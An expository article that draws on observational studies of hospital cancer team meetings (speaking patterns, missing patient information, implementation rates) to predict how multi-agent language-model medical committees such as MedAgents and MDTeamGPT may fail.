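# What research on hospital team meetings predicts for AI committees

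## How hospital team meetings and AI committees work

A multidisciplinary team meeting is a regular hospital meeting, usually weekly, in which doctors and nurses from several specialties go through a list of patients and recommend a treatment for each. These meetings ("team meetings" for short) are best known from cancer care, where they are also called tumour boards. An AI committee is software that follows the same pattern. Several copies of a language model, each instructed to answer as a particular specialist, give opinions on one case, usually exchange them, and produce a joint answer.

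Many studies describe how hospital team meetings go wrong. Because developers have copied the form of these meetings in AI committees, the studies should help predict how the committees will go wrong too, though how much they help depends on the details of both.

### The hospital meeting

The UK Department of Health's definition of a multidisciplinary team, which *Analysing Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Patient Management* reproduces, is a group of people from different disciplines who meet at a set time, in a room or by video, and who are "each able to contribute independently" to decisions about the patient. A group whose other members only agree with the surgeon would not meet this definition.

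Soukup, Murtagh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer* that a British cancer meeting cannot begin until six professional groups are present. Surgeons and oncologists (who treat with drugs and radiation) attend because they will probably carry out the treatment. Radiologists interpret the scans, and histopathologists interpret the tissue samples. Cancer nurse specialists often know most about what the patient wants and how he or she lives. These five groups are all supposed to contribute to every patient's plan. The sixth is the coordinator, an administrator who organises the meeting, prepares the files and types the outcome into the patient's record. The patient is not a required participant. Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2018) report in *Successful strategies in implementing a multidisciplinary team working* that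 one of the clinical members, most often a surgeon, usually chairs the meeting, although some teams have no chair.

NHS England's *Streamlining Multi-Disciplinary Team Meetings* (2020) makes the clinician who refers a case responsible for giving the meeting accurate information. It also lists the minimum data for patients whose cases the team will note without discussing, which gives a fair idea of what a complete case includes: the diagnosis and its date, the stage of the cancer, the patient's general fitness, other illnesses, relevant genetic tests, suitable clinical trials, and the patient's preference if known.

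Soukup and colleagues divide what happens next into four stages, using a scheme from research on small groups. In orientation, somebody presents the patient and states what the team has to settle. In discussion, members exchange facts and opinions, compare the options and catch one another's mistakes. In decision, the team combines its opinions into one recommendation, which somebody states aloud for the coordinator to record. Implementation comes after the meeting, and the responsible clinician and the patient decide whether to act on the recommendation. Even if the team has done its work well, its recommendation may therefore not be carried out, for instance because the patient doesn't want the operation.

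Tumour boards are older in the United States than in Britain. Patkar, Acosta and colleagues (2011), in *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings*, trace the American boards back to around 1960 and describe them as mainly educational at first, with doctors presenting interesting cases for their colleagues to learn from. Planning the care of the patient being discussed became the main purpose much later.

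In Britain, the meetings grew out of concern that cancer care was uneven. Haward (2003), in *Using service guidance to shape the delivery of cancer services*, recalls that the UK did worse than many similar countries in international comparisons, and that people suspected a patient's chances depended on which hospital doctor received the first referral, since that doctor might not specialise in the patient's cancer. The Calman-Hine report of 1995, the country's first national policy for cancer services, recommended that all patients have access to organised multidisciplinary care.

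Team meetings became compulsory in steps, although people often date the requirement to that report. Guidance on breast cancer in 1996 named the core members of a team, expected each to specialise in breast cancer within their own discipline, and set a minimum caseload of more than 100 new patients a year. The National Cancer Plan of 2000 then made team review mandatory. *Do Multidisciplinary Team (MDT) processes influence survival in patients with colorectal cancer?* quotes the plan as requiring the health service to set up a team for each cancer site from 2001 and to have all patients reviewed. Written service standards and rounds of peer review reinforced the requirement. *Factors influencing the quality and functioning of oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* lists guidelines in the Netherlands, France, the United States and Australia, as well as Britain, that call for discussion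 of nearly every cancer patient before the first treatment.

The British rule has since loosened. NHS England now lets teams list a patient without discussion when an agreed standard treatment fits. The government's cancer plan of February 2026 also addresses reform of the meetings, which the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed in *Cancer Plan reflects RCR priorities for improving cancer care* (2026). The King's Fund, a health policy think tank, went further and called discussing every case in the present format "unsustainable", as reported in Clinical Services Journal's *National Cancer Plan risks falling short, warns King's Fund report*.

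### Why developers copy it

Developers of AI committees say they model them on hospital team meetings. Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *MedAgents*, took their inspiration from hospital consultation, which they call "common and effective", though whether team meetings help patients is a harder question than that phrase suggests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MDTeamGPT*, add that human consultations take a great deal of time and staff and remain open to oversights, biased thinking and poor communication. The hope is that the software will keep the strengths of a team of specialists without the human weaknesses.

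Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) make a more general case for imitation in *Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors*, a comment article in *Nature*. They start from the European Union's AI Act, which requires that a human overseer be able to understand the limits of a high-risk system. The usual ways of explaining an AI prediction don't help doctors much. For example, software can highlight which pixels in a photograph of a mole most influenced its prediction, but an experienced dermatologist may still be unable to tell whether those pixels mean anything medically.

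Banerji and colleagues argue that team meetings already deal with a problem of this kind. Few people can interpret both scans and tissue samples, so members discuss concepts that everyone in the room understands, such as the tumour's stage and grade or the patient's frailty, rather than raw data. Banerji and colleagues think clinical AI should justify its predictions in the same terms. They concede that group decisions among people are often fallible, partly because of time pressure, decision fatigue and group politics, which they think AI could ease.

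The article's leading example is the concept bottleneck model, a single model trained to predict intermediate concepts, such as tumour stage, as well as the final outcome. The article does not propose a committee. If a bottleneck model assigns the wrong stage, the clinical team can spot and correct the error, which changes the calculation behind the answer and produces a revised prediction. An AI committee also produces text in clinical vocabulary, but a well-phrased paragraph from a "cardiologist" agent is not guaranteed to have influenced the committee's final choice. The article supports the general idea of learning from team meetings much more strongly than it supports any particular committee of chatbots.

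### One case through MedAgents

A language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is one running instance of a model, with its own instructions and its own view of the case. An agent becomes a "cardiologist" through a role prompt, which is an instruction to act as a given specialist. In MedAgents, the prompt begins "You are a medical expert in the domain of", followed by the name of the field. The role prompt adds no knowledge to the model, but Tang and colleagues argue that it helps because a model may hold medical knowledge that a plain question doesn't bring out.

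One of their worked examples is an exam question about a 23-year-old student. Once a month he has chest discomfort, shortness of breath, shakiness and heavy sweating. He fears having an episode in public and avoids leaving home. His physical examination is normal. The task is to choose the best drug for long-term management from citalopram, lithium, lorazepam, propranolol and quetiapine.

The system first selects its members. In one call, it prompts the model to sort the case into five fields of medicine, and the model returns cardiology, psychiatry, pulmonology, endocrinology and neurology. In the general design, a second call picks two more fields to suit the answer options, but the printed example shows only the first five.

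Each specialist agent then writes an analysis without access to the others'. The cardiology agent's text notes that the symptoms are not typical of heart disease in someone so young and favours citalopram, an antidepressant of the SSRI class. The neurology agent also comes out for citalopram. The endocrinology agent describes how drugs of this class act on the body's stress hormones. The pulmonology agent raises the possibility of hyperventilation and favours propranolol, which slows the heart. The psychiatry agent, whose field has the strongest claim to this patient, writes about quetiapine, an antipsychotic. (The option specialists, where the system uses them, come in after this point. They receive all the earlier analyses and go through the answer choices one by one.)

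Next, a synthesiser combines the other agents' opinions, as the chair does in a meeting. It is told to extract the key knowledge from the analyses and write a single report. The first version recommends citalopram together with propranolol, which is not one of the five answers. The recommendation no longer includes quetiapine.

The report goes back to the specialists, who answer only yes or no on whether it is consistent with their opinions. The psychiatry, pulmonology and endocrinology agents vote yes, and the cardiology and neurology agents vote no. The flawed report would have passed under majority rule, but MedAgents requires unanimity, so each dissenting agent proposes a change and the model revises the report. The second version recommends citalopram alone. Voting and revision continue until every agent votes yes, for at most five rounds. After the fifth round, the report goes forward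 even if some agents still object.

The agents can reach "consensus" without any of them being persuaded to change its view. According to the published algorithm, a voting agent receives the current report, the name of its field and the voting instruction, but not its own earlier analysis. When the psychiatry agent approved a report without quetiapine, it was therefore judging the report afresh, not reconsidering its earlier support for the drug. A hospital psychiatrist who had just argued for a drug would remember that argument when voting.

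Finally, a decision-maker agent receives the question, the options and the last report, and returns a single letter, here A for citalopram. The student's case takes about two dozen calls, including those for the two option specialists and a second vote by all five members. All the calls go to the same model, which was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 in these experiments. Tang and colleagues put the average time at roughly 40 seconds a question.

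### Where the designs differ

Other AI committees are organised differently from MedAgents. In MDTeamGPT, the system of Chen and colleagues, an agent in the role of a primary care doctor picks specialists from a fixed roster of eight, and a "lead physician" agent acts as synthesiser after every round. Self-consistency, a method that Tang and colleagues use for comparison, involves no discussion. The same model answers the same question five times, with some randomness in its wording, and the most common answer is chosen. MDAgents sorts cases by difficulty before convening any agents.

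| | Hospital team meeting | MedAgents | MDTeamGPT | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | People with different training | One model, several role prompts | One model, several role prompts | One model, one prompt, repeated runs |
| Facts of the case | Some common to all, some known to one member | The same question text for every specialist | The same case text for every specialist | The same question text for every run |
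| Exchange | Open conversation | Votes on a common report and proposed edits | Repeated rounds, with summaries of earlier ones | None |
| Last word | Responsible clinician and patient | Decision-making agent | Unanimity or majority, then a safety reviewer | Majority |

The top row may matter most. Doctors differ in what they know, so they tend to be wrong about different patients, and one can catch another's mistake. A role prompt changes what an agent writes about, but if the model has never learned a fact, none of the specialists it plays will know it. The degree to which members are wrong on the same cases is called error correlation. Developers can try to reduce it by mixing models from different companies, since a committee doesn't need one model to play every part. Tang and colleagues mention mixing models only as an idea for future work.

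The facts of the case are separate from medical knowledge. Shared information is what every member knows before the discussion starts, and unshared information is what only one member knows. Another patient in the MedAgents paper is a 66-year-old man with a past heart attack, recurrent stomach ulcers and a possible lung tumour. In a hospital, the radiologist might have seen something on his scan that is not yet in the notes, and perhaps only the nurse has heard that he dreads surgery. Hospital teams meet in large part to pool such facts. In MedAgents, every specialist starts from the same paragraph about the patient, so the agents can disagree about what it means but have no unshared information. A developer could instead give each agent a different part of the file, and the committee would then face the hospital team's problem of getting members to share what only they know.

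When agents exchange opinions, a good argument can correct an error, but a confident one can also spread it. Chen and colleagues try to reduce that risk while keeping the benefit. Their specialists answer the first round without seeing one another's answers. The lead physician then sorts the statements under four headings: points of agreement, points of conflict, points that only one specialist raised, and an overall synthesis. From the third round on, each agent receives only the summaries of the previous two rounds, partly to keep the others from influencing it too much. The heading for points that only one specialist raised is useful because it reserves a place in the record for a lone observation, which the four-stage scheme for hospital meetings does not.

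MDTeamGPT gives the specialists up to ten rounds to agree. If they don't, it takes the majority answer, or picks at random among the agents' choices if the vote is tied. A safety and ethics reviewer then checks the outcome and settles the final conclusion. In MedAgents, the synthesiser (called a "medical assistant") can steer the outcome because the decision-maker receives its report and not the individual opinions. An argument that the synthesiser omits is lost unless a voting agent happens to produce it again. A hospital chair can also steer the outcome, but the others have heard the whole conversation and can object to the summary. MedAgents finishes when it produces an answer, while MDTeamGPT goes on to compare its conclusion with the known correct answer. It then stores a summary of the case, in one collection for successes and another for errors, to help with later consultations. Neither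 system has to explain a recommendation to a patient or find out later whether anybody followed it.

### Predicting AI failures from human ones

Causes are a safer guide than resemblance to which hospital failures will turn up in AI committees. A failure of hospital meetings should carry over only if whatever causes it in hospitals is also present in the AI system. Resemblance is a poor guide because the same words can describe very different processes. MedAgents, for example, has a "cardiologist" and a "vote" because its developers put those words into the prompts.

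Fatigue is the easiest problem to make a prediction about. In long meetings, people get tired and hungry, and their attention drops. One team member told Cancer Research UK, in a passage that Soukup and colleagues quote, that the team sometimes discusses up to 70 patients after a full day of clinics and finishes after seven in the evening. The team member asked, "Would you want to be number 70?" A language model has no body, so if the system starts each case afresh, quality should not fall as the list goes on.

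AI agents could still show something that looks like fatigue. Chen and colleagues say they designed their short summaries because long discussions make a model slower and less accurate, and they refer to the model's "cognitive load". This problem comes from the amount of text the model has to process, so it should grow with the length of a single discussion, not with the number of patients already seen. Shortening the transcript might therefore help the agents, but giving them a break would not.

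A team member may know a relevant fact and fail to mention it because nobody asked. This can happen even when the member isn't tired, either because they don't realise the others lack the fact or because the question before the team is about something else. Both can be true of an AI agent that has part of a file and an instruction to comment on the heart. The format can make things worse. For example, an agent that may answer only yes or no can't add that the patient is allergic to the proposed drug. This failure may well occur in AI committees too, at least where agents hold unshared information. There is much less room for it in MedAgents as built, where all the specialists get the same text.

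One weakness of the rule is that language models learn from text written by people. A junior doctor may defer to a senior surgeon because the surgeon can affect her career. An agent has no career, so under the rule it should not defer. But its training text contains many examples of juniors deferring to seniors, and it may reproduce that pattern when a prompt identifies a speaker as a senior surgeon. A hospital remedy such as protecting juniors from reprisals would then not help, because fear of reprisals would not be the cause of the agent's deference. A simple experiment could test for this deference by keeping an argument word for word the same, changing only the speaker's title, and checking whether the other agents' answers change.

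## Who speaks in cancer meetings: 822 filmed case discussions

Some of the most detailed evidence on how teams spend their meetings comes from video. Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *A multicentre cross‐sectional observational study of cancer multidisciplinary teams*, filmed three English cancer teams between September 2015 and July 2016. The teams treated breast, colorectal and gynaecological cancers, each at a different university hospital. They had 44 members in total: 12 surgeons, 12 cancer nurse specialists, six oncologists, six radiologists, five histopathologists and three coordinators. The researchers filmed each team for twelve weeks with a small camera whose recording light was switched off. They left out each team's first two meetings to give people time to forget about the camera, which left 30 meetings and 822 case discussions.

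The breast team discussed each patient for an average of 2 minutes 25 seconds, the gynaecology team for 2 minutes 30 and the colorectal team for 3 minutes 2. The paper also gives an overall average of 1 minute 34, which must be a mistake because it is lower than all three. Weighting the teams by their number of cases gives about 2 minutes 36. The breast and colorectal meetings lasted around an hour. The gynaecology team discussed about 40 patients per meeting, and its longest meeting took four hours. *Multi-disciplinary team meetings for lung cancer in Norway and Denmark* reports a longer average of just over five minutes per patient, across 69 cases.

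### Three ways of scoring a conversation

Soukup and colleagues scored the discussions with three instruments. In one of them, the Metric for the Observation of Decision-making (MODe), an observer gives a mark from 1 to 5 for each of six kinds of information the team hears: the patient's history, the scans, the tissue results, other illnesses, psychosocial circumstances (such as family, work and state of mind) and the patient's views on treatment. The observer also marks the contributions of the surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, histopathologists, nurses and chair.

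*Process quality of decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer team meetings* (Hahlweg, Didi and colleagues, 2017) includes an adapted version of the scale that defines each score. The patient's views score 5 if somebody who has met the patient presents them in detail, 3 if somebody offers a vague memory or a good second-hand account, and 1 if nobody mentions them. An average close to 1 therefore means that in most cases nobody raised the subject. In the filmed meetings, the combined MODe score averaged 23.8 on a scale from 11 to 55.

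In Bales Interaction Process Analysis, a method from small-group research, an observer counts twelve kinds of act and sorts them into four groups: asking questions, giving answers, positive reactions and negative reactions. "Giving answers" covers any suggestion, opinion or piece of information, whether or not somebody asked for it. "Negative reactions" include antagonism, disagreement, hesitation, asking for help and whispering to a neighbour.

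The Measure of case-Discussion Complexity (MeDiC) rates how difficult each case is. It combines a checklist of 26 clinical items with a count of logistical problems, such as a missing report or an absent radiologist.

Second observers independently scored 15–20% of the discussions, and their totals agreed closely with the lead observer's (0.93 or better on each instrument, where 1 is perfect agreement). But none of the instruments measures whether the team chose the right treatment, and Soukup and colleagues did not follow the patients to find out. A team could present every fact, hear from every specialty and still recommend the wrong operation.

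### What went with better discussions

The researchers used multiple regression to see which features of a discussion went with higher scores. Each coefficient is the expected difference in score between two discussions that differ by one unit on one factor and match on all the others. For example, in the regression for the contribution score, the coefficient for questions is 0.13. If members ask ten more questions about one patient than about an otherwise comparable patient, the expected contribution score is 1.3 points higher.

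| Difference between two otherwise similar discussions | Information score | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|
| One more question | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| One more answer, opinion or suggestion | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| One more negative reaction | −0.14 | No clear difference |
| One more minute available per remaining patient | +0.27 | +0.25 |
| One more logistical problem | −0.71 | −0.44 |
| One more point of clinical complexity | +0.13 | +0.20 |
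| One more person present | +0.16 | No clear difference |
| More men than women, compared with equal numbers | −1.32 | No clear difference |
| More women than men, compared with equal numbers | −0.70 | No clear difference |
| One more decision already made in the meeting | No clear difference | −0.07 |

The paper's text swaps its references to the two results tables. It also gives 0.27 as the effect of an answer on the information score, but that is the standardised coefficient, measured in standard deviations. The effect in points is 0.07.

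The factors in the model account for 52% of the variation in contribution scores and 28% in information scores. Part of the 52% reflects overlap between the measures of talking and contributing. When a radiologist answers a question, the answer adds to the Bales count and can also raise the MODe contribution score.

Logistical problems have the largest coefficients among the things a hospital could fix, and they were also common. Soukup, Lamb and colleagues analysed the same recordings in *Cancer multidisciplinary team meetings: impact of logistical challenges on communication and decision-making* (2022) and found at least one such problem in about 41% of cases. In 123 cases, the scan or tissue results were not ready. In 107, a specialist needed for the decision was absent. In 40, nobody in the room had seen the patient, and in seven, somebody had mixed up which side of the body the tumour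 was on.

Members asked more questions when paperwork or results were missing, and information scores were lower in those cases. Questions are therefore sometimes a sign that preparation has failed, which makes it harder to read their positive coefficient as advice to ask more of them. The result is also more striking, because questions went with better scores even though they were often a response to problems.

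The result for negative reactions is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Negative reactions were associated with lower information scores but not with lower contribution scores, where the coefficient was −0.01. The timing is also in doubt. The text says the harm occurred in the second half of meetings and suggests that tired people were losing control of their emotions. But by the coding in the results table, the −0.14 coefficient is for the first half, and the second-half coefficient is close to zero. Because Bales's system counts every disagreement as negative, the coefficient can't distinguish a surgeon being rude from a radiologist correctly objecting to a plan.

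The gender result may be unreliable because the paper's counts conflict. The paper reports that men made up two-thirds of attendance at the gynaecology meetings, which covered 396 cases, but that men outnumbered women in only 55 discussions across the whole study.

### From the first patient to the last

Contribution scores averaged 13.10 in the first half of a meeting and 10.64 in the second. Information scores fell less, from 12.3 to 11.59. In the second half, members asked fewer questions (5.22 per case, down from 7.15) and showed fewer positive reactions (2.47, down from 4.04) and more negative ones (3.17, up from 2.15). They offered about as many answers and opinions as in the first half.

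The later cases were clinically simpler, with complexity falling from 4.00 to 3.19, apparently because teams tend to take difficult patients first. Simple cases need less discussion, so the part of the drop due to lower complexity could be harmless. The regression suggests that this part is only about 0.16 of the 2.46 points lost, at 0.20 points per unit of complexity. Time pressure explains even less, since the time left per remaining patient fell only from 2.62 to 2.37 minutes.

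Position in the list matters more. A typical patient in the second half came about 15 places later than one in the first, a difference of roughly one point at 0.07 points per decision. The model also includes a separate penalty of 1.51 points for the second half, but that figure appears to apply only to a discussion where nobody asks or says anything, because the effect of talking can differ between the halves in this model. In a simpler model, the penalty is 0.53 points and could easily be due to chance.

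A case's position in the meeting is an imperfect measure of tiredness, because attendance also changed as the meeting went on. The abstract reports a smaller group in the second half, while the table shows a slightly larger one (9.60 people, against 9.02 in the first half). The correlations help to reconcile the two. Attendance rose gradually during the first half and dropped markedly towards the end of the second, so fewer people discussed the last patients on the list.

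Wihl, Rosell and colleagues (2021), in *Contributions to Multidisciplinary Team Meetings in Cancer Care*, found a hint of the same decline in Swedish meetings that covered at most 18 patients. Information scores were 0.7 points lower from the tenth case on, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Neither study randomized the order of the patients, so the effect of fatigue can't be separated from other differences between early and late cases.

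### Who does the talking

British policy expects all five clinical professions to contribute to a patient's plan. Soukup and colleagues transcribed 24 of the 822 discussions in detail to see how often this happens. All five professions spoke in only two discussions (8%), four spoke in 38%, three in 29% and two in 25%. In the gynaecology team, five of the eight transcribed discussions were conversations between a surgeon and a pathologist.

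Surgeons took part in every stage, from presenting the patient to stating the decision, in 83% of the transcribed cases. Nurses spoke during the discussion stage in 46% and never took part in stating the decision. The 8% estimate is unreliable because it rests on two cases, and the researchers chose the 24 cases partly for clear sound and similar length. Silence is hard to interpret, since a radiologist who says nothing may have been ignored or may have nothing to add about a patient whose scan is normal.

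Larger studies support the general picture but do not settle the exact figure. Wihl and colleagues used MODe to rate 349 discussions of brain tumours, sarcomas and cancers of the liver and bile ducts. The chair averaged 3.7 out of 5 for contribution, surgeons 3.6, radiologists 3.4, oncologists 3.1 and nurses 1.3. In the London breast cancer team studied in *Analysing Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Patient Management*, surgeons scored 4.65 and nurses 1.79.

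Pathologists' scores varied widely between teams. They scored 4.51 in the London breast meetings and only 1.5 in the Swedish ones. Nurses' scores were more consistently low. Small differences between professions mean little, however, because the Swedish observers' agreement on individual items ranged from good to none.

In Hamburg, Hahlweg and colleagues watched 249 case discussions in 29 meetings. The observers were psychologists and did not feel qualified to judge medical contributions, so they did not score the professions separately. On average, 18 professionals were in the room for a meeting and 4.5 people spoke about each case. The observers thought the teams got on well (4.4 out of 5) but gave the chairs an average of 1.9, with the lowest possible mark in 58% of cases.

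*How multidisciplinary are multidisciplinary team meetings in cancer care?* (Horlait, Baes and colleagues, 2019) provides good evidence that nurses' silence in meetings is not explained by their being quiet people or having little to say. The study covers 59 meetings of three kinds in five Belgian hospitals. In the formal tumour meetings, which Belgian law regulates, nurses and psychologists attended but did not actively contribute information or take part in the decision. On ward rounds, a nurse usually opened by describing the patient's latest changes. In ward meetings, everybody spoke, including social workers, dietitians and palliative care nurses.

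In the ward meetings, teams sometimes changed a treatment plan from the formal meeting after hearing from the other professions about the patient's family, state of mind or wishes. These professions had been silent in the formal meetings. The Belgian study is descriptive and doesn't count how often plans changed, but it suggests that a meeting's format strongly affects who speaks.

Soukup, Petrides and colleagues (2016), in *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*, analysed 1,045 case reviews by four London teams, all chaired by surgeons. The chairing score tended to be lower when the surgical contribution was higher (a correlation of −0.19). The researchers think this is because it is hard to run a meeting and argue a case at once. That is plausible, but the correlation is weak, and an observer who credits a remark to the surgeon may be less likely to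 credit it to the chair.

Members don't necessarily see a problem with rank. For *Team functioning across different tumour types* (2021), Hitz, Ribi and colleagues surveyed 181 doctors at a Swiss cancer centre. On a scale from 1 to 7, the doctors gave an average of 5.6 to the statement that expertise, not position, determines decisions. Some of their colleagues were more critical in interviews, and one head of department complained that meetings could become "more of a power show than really patient-centered".

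### Which facts go missing

Teams hear far more about the tumour than about the patient. Four studies that used versions of MODe found similar results, though the hospitals were in different countries and treated different cancers.

| Average score out of 5 | Wihl and colleagues, Sweden | *Analysing Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Patient Management*, London | Hahlweg and colleagues, Germany | Hitz and colleagues, Switzerland* |
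|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 3.4 | 3.91 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Scans | 4.7 | 3.62 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Tissue results | 2.5 | 4.42 | Not scored | 2.4 |
| Other illnesses | 1.9 | 1.36 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Psychosocial circumstances | 1.4 | 1.69 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Patient's views | 1.1 | 1.47 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

*Cases in which the team reached a decision.

In Hamburg, nobody presented the patient's views in 86% of cases, or any psychosocial information in 80%. Wihl, Rosell and colleagues (2021), in *Medical and Nonmedical Information during Multidisciplinary Team Meetings in Cancer Care*, noted what people said in 336 Swedish discussions. Somebody mentioned the patient's preferences in 4.2% of them, psychological state in 8.9% and other illnesses in 48.5%. Remarks about what the patient was like, such as "very nice person" or "not easy to deal with", came up in 11.3%, nearly three times as often as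 preferences.

Teams differed widely in how often they mentioned other illnesses. The liver and bile duct team did so in 71% of cases and the sarcoma team in 21%. Wihl and colleagues suggest that the liver team has more reason to ask about them, because it often considers major surgery together with chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Leaving out other illnesses may therefore be sensible in some cases.

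More time does not clearly solve the problem. *Patients' Non-Medical Characteristics Contribute to Collective Medical Decision-Making* covers 290 cases, with discussions that lasted seven minutes on average. Members still mentioned non-medical facts spontaneously in only a third of them, compared with 28% for any non-medical fact in the Swedish data.

Often somebody in the room could have supplied what was missing. In the Swiss meetings, the doctor presenting the case had nearly always seen the patient, yet the patient's views scored 1.6 at best. The hospital did not regard this as a failure. It expected the treating doctor to discuss preferences with the patient after the meeting. That is a reasonable division of labour if the meeting offers several options, but less so if it settles on one operation that the patient would never accept. (What happens to such recommendations afterwards is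 a separate subject.)

The 2016 London study suggests that nurses and oncologists might supply the missing facts. Soukup and colleagues found that scores for their contributions tended to rise and fall with scores for information about the patient's views and psychosocial circumstances. The teams were more likely to reach a decision when this group of scores was high.

Teams can nevertheless decide without having seen the patient, and in the London breast meetings this did not make the team noticeably more hesitant. No member had seen the patient beforehand in 72 of 346 cases. The team made a recommendation in 68 of those 72 (94%), compared with 92% when somebody had seen the patient. Some of the 72 cases may have been routine.

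### What to expect from AI committees

Unequal speaking time should largely disappear in AI committees. MedAgents gives its specialist agents set turns, so a "surgeon" agent can't take up the others' time. Rank may also matter less, if agents don't defer to job titles.

But equal turns don't guarantee a full range of views. MedAgents selects its members from fields of medicine, so nurses, who say little in hospital meetings, may be missing from the committee altogether. A "nurse" agent would be easy to add, but it would not have met the patient. It could remind the others that the patient's wishes and family circumstances matter, but it couldn't report what they are.

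Missing patient information is the failure most likely to recur in AI committees. If nobody collects a fact, or somebody knows it and doesn't pass it on, it never reaches the file, and an AI committee that works from the file has no other source. The committee may even be worse off than the hospital team, because a doctor who hears a plan for major surgery may remember that the patient dreads operations, while agents that have all read the same file can't supply what it leaves out.

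Exam questions will not reveal this weakness, because their writers include the facts that the answer depends on. A better test would take complete files, remove the patient's wishes or other illnesses from some of them, and record whether the committee notices the gap, asks for the information or goes ahead without it. The committee could fill the gap only by asking the doctor or the patient. The results could be compared with the London breast team's 94%.

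An AI committee doesn't tire, but the quality of its answers could still fall towards the end of a clinic list. To save money, a developer might put the whole list into one context (the text a model can see when it writes an answer), so that the clinical guidelines need to appear only once. The model might then overlook details in the very long text, copy the pattern of its earlier answers or attach one patient's allergy to another.

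This is easier to test in models than in people. A researcher could give a model 40 cases with known answers, first each in a fresh context, then all together in many random orders. If the model gets the same case wrong more often when it comes 38th than when it comes third, the case's difficulty can't be the reason. The researcher could then place a single case after an equally long stretch of irrelevant text. A similar loss of accuracy would point to length, while a smaller one would suggest that the text of the other cases was interfering.

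## Why recommendations are not carried out after the meeting

Researchers measure how often doctors and patients depart from a team's recommendation by comparing meeting minutes with the treatment patients later received. Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026) reviewed these comparisons in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* and found that hospitals carried out between 64% and 96% of recommendations.

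The reasons a recommendation was not carried out can reveal what the team didn't know, so they are much more useful for predicting what an AI committee will miss than just knowing how often this happens. A doctor who drops a plan for chemotherapy may be ignoring good advice, or may have just discovered that the patient's heart couldn't tolerate it.

### Twelve teams in and around London

*Improving the effectiveness of multidisciplinary team meetings for patients with chronic diseases* (Raine, Wallace and colleagues, 2014) followed twelve teams: four for cancer, two for heart failure, two memory clinics and four community mental health teams. The researchers observed 370 meetings between December 2010 and December 2012. The teams discussed 3,184 patients and made a treatment plan for 2,654 of them. At least three months later, the researchers checked the patients' medical records to see whether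 the plans had been carried out.

The researchers judged a decision by whether it was carried out, rather than by guidelines or health outcomes, because guidelines rarely settle what to do for a patient with several illnesses, and effects on health may take a year or more to appear. They also reasoned that a plan is less likely to be carried out if the team has overlooked another illness or the patient's wishes.

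The teams' hospitals and clinics carried out 78% of the plans that the researchers could classify (1,967 of 2,512). The rate ranged from 65% in one mental health team to 94% in one memory clinic.

Patients from poorer areas were less likely to get the planned care. The rate was 85% for the least deprived fifth of areas and 73% for the most deprived, and the difference remained after adjustment for disease type and team features. Refusals don't seem to explain the difference. Raine's group found that patient or family choice accounted for 16% of the decisions not carried out in the poorer areas and 14% in the others. The gap was larger for missed appointments (13% against 7%) and changes in circumstances (14% against 8%), such as leaving the team's care. Some of that gap probably comes from the mental health teams, which mostly served poorer areas and recorded 25 of the 36 missed appointments.

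The odds of implementation were 25% lower for each additional profession at a meeting. (If a team carries out 80% of its plans, the odds are 4 to 1. Lowering them by 25% gives 3 to 1, or 75%.) This trend came mainly from the memory clinics and mental health teams. One memory clinic, which existed mainly to make diagnoses, usually had two or three professions present and carried out 94% of its plans. The other had five or six professions, also dealt with matters such as smoke alarms and state benefits, and carried out 76%. The clinics' different jobs, rather than the number of professions, could account for much of the gap.

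The mental health teams offer better evidence that involving more professions can make recommendations less likely to be carried out. The share carried out fell from 76% when three professions attended to 67% when four did. Observers saw discussions jump from medication to housing to employment without anybody summing up what the team had decided. The staff member responsible for the patient might then not know which suggestions to act on, and rarely had a full record to consult.

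The study gives no direct support to the researchers' idea that more plans are carried out when teams mention a patient's preferences, other illnesses or health habits. When teams mentioned preferences, 75% of plans were carried out, compared with 79% when nobody mentioned them. Mentioning other illnesses or health habits made no clear difference either. The measure of preferences was crude, since it counted any preference, even a general reluctance to see doctors. Teams may also bring up preferences mostly when they expect difficulty.

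### How the definition changes the rate

Raine's group counted partly completed decisions as implemented, including a biopsy that the doctor abandoned because the patient lost consciousness. They counted a decision as not implemented if the records didn't mention it, reasoning that doctors seldom write down that they have not done something. The records showed that 355 decisions had not gone ahead and didn't mention another 306. Nearly half of the decisions counted as not implemented may therefore have been carried out but not recorded.

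A study from Bonn makes it possible to see how much such choices matter. Hollunder, Herrlinger and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions*, checked 3,815 recommendations by three tumour boards. Patients received exactly what the board had recommended in 65.5% of cases and part of it in 14.4%. They received something completely different in 8.3%, and in 11.7% the records didn't settle the matter. These figures can produce very different headlines:

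| How to count the same Bonn cases | Share carried out |
|---|---|
| Only recommendations followed in full | 66% |
| Full or partial, with unknown cases counted as failures | 80% |
| Full or partial, with unknown cases left out | 91% |

The three answers cover most of the range in Schweiger and colleagues' review, so hospitals may differ less than their published rates suggest. *Guideline adherence of tumor board recommendations in lung cancer* supports this. The hospital it studied carried out 81% of 725 recommendations, but for 58% of the rest the researchers had lost track of the patient. Confirmed departures were about 8% of all recommendations, almost the same as the Bonn figure for complete deviation.

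Vinod, Wellege and colleagues (2021) audited nine cancer meetings at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney for *Translation of oncology multidisciplinary team meeting (MDTM) recommendations into clinical practice*. *Implementation rate and effects of multidisciplinary team meetings on decision making* (Ichikawa, Uematsu and colleagues, 2022) cites that audit, the Bonn study and one other for a usual non-implementation rate of 7.8% to 8.7%. It also lists the Sydney audit among studies that linked non-implementation to the site of the tumour and to the patient's other illnesses. Schweiger and colleagues report that poor documentation accounted for 58.8% of the departures from recommendations in a 2025 study by Ernst and colleagues, and they describe the Sydney findings as similar.

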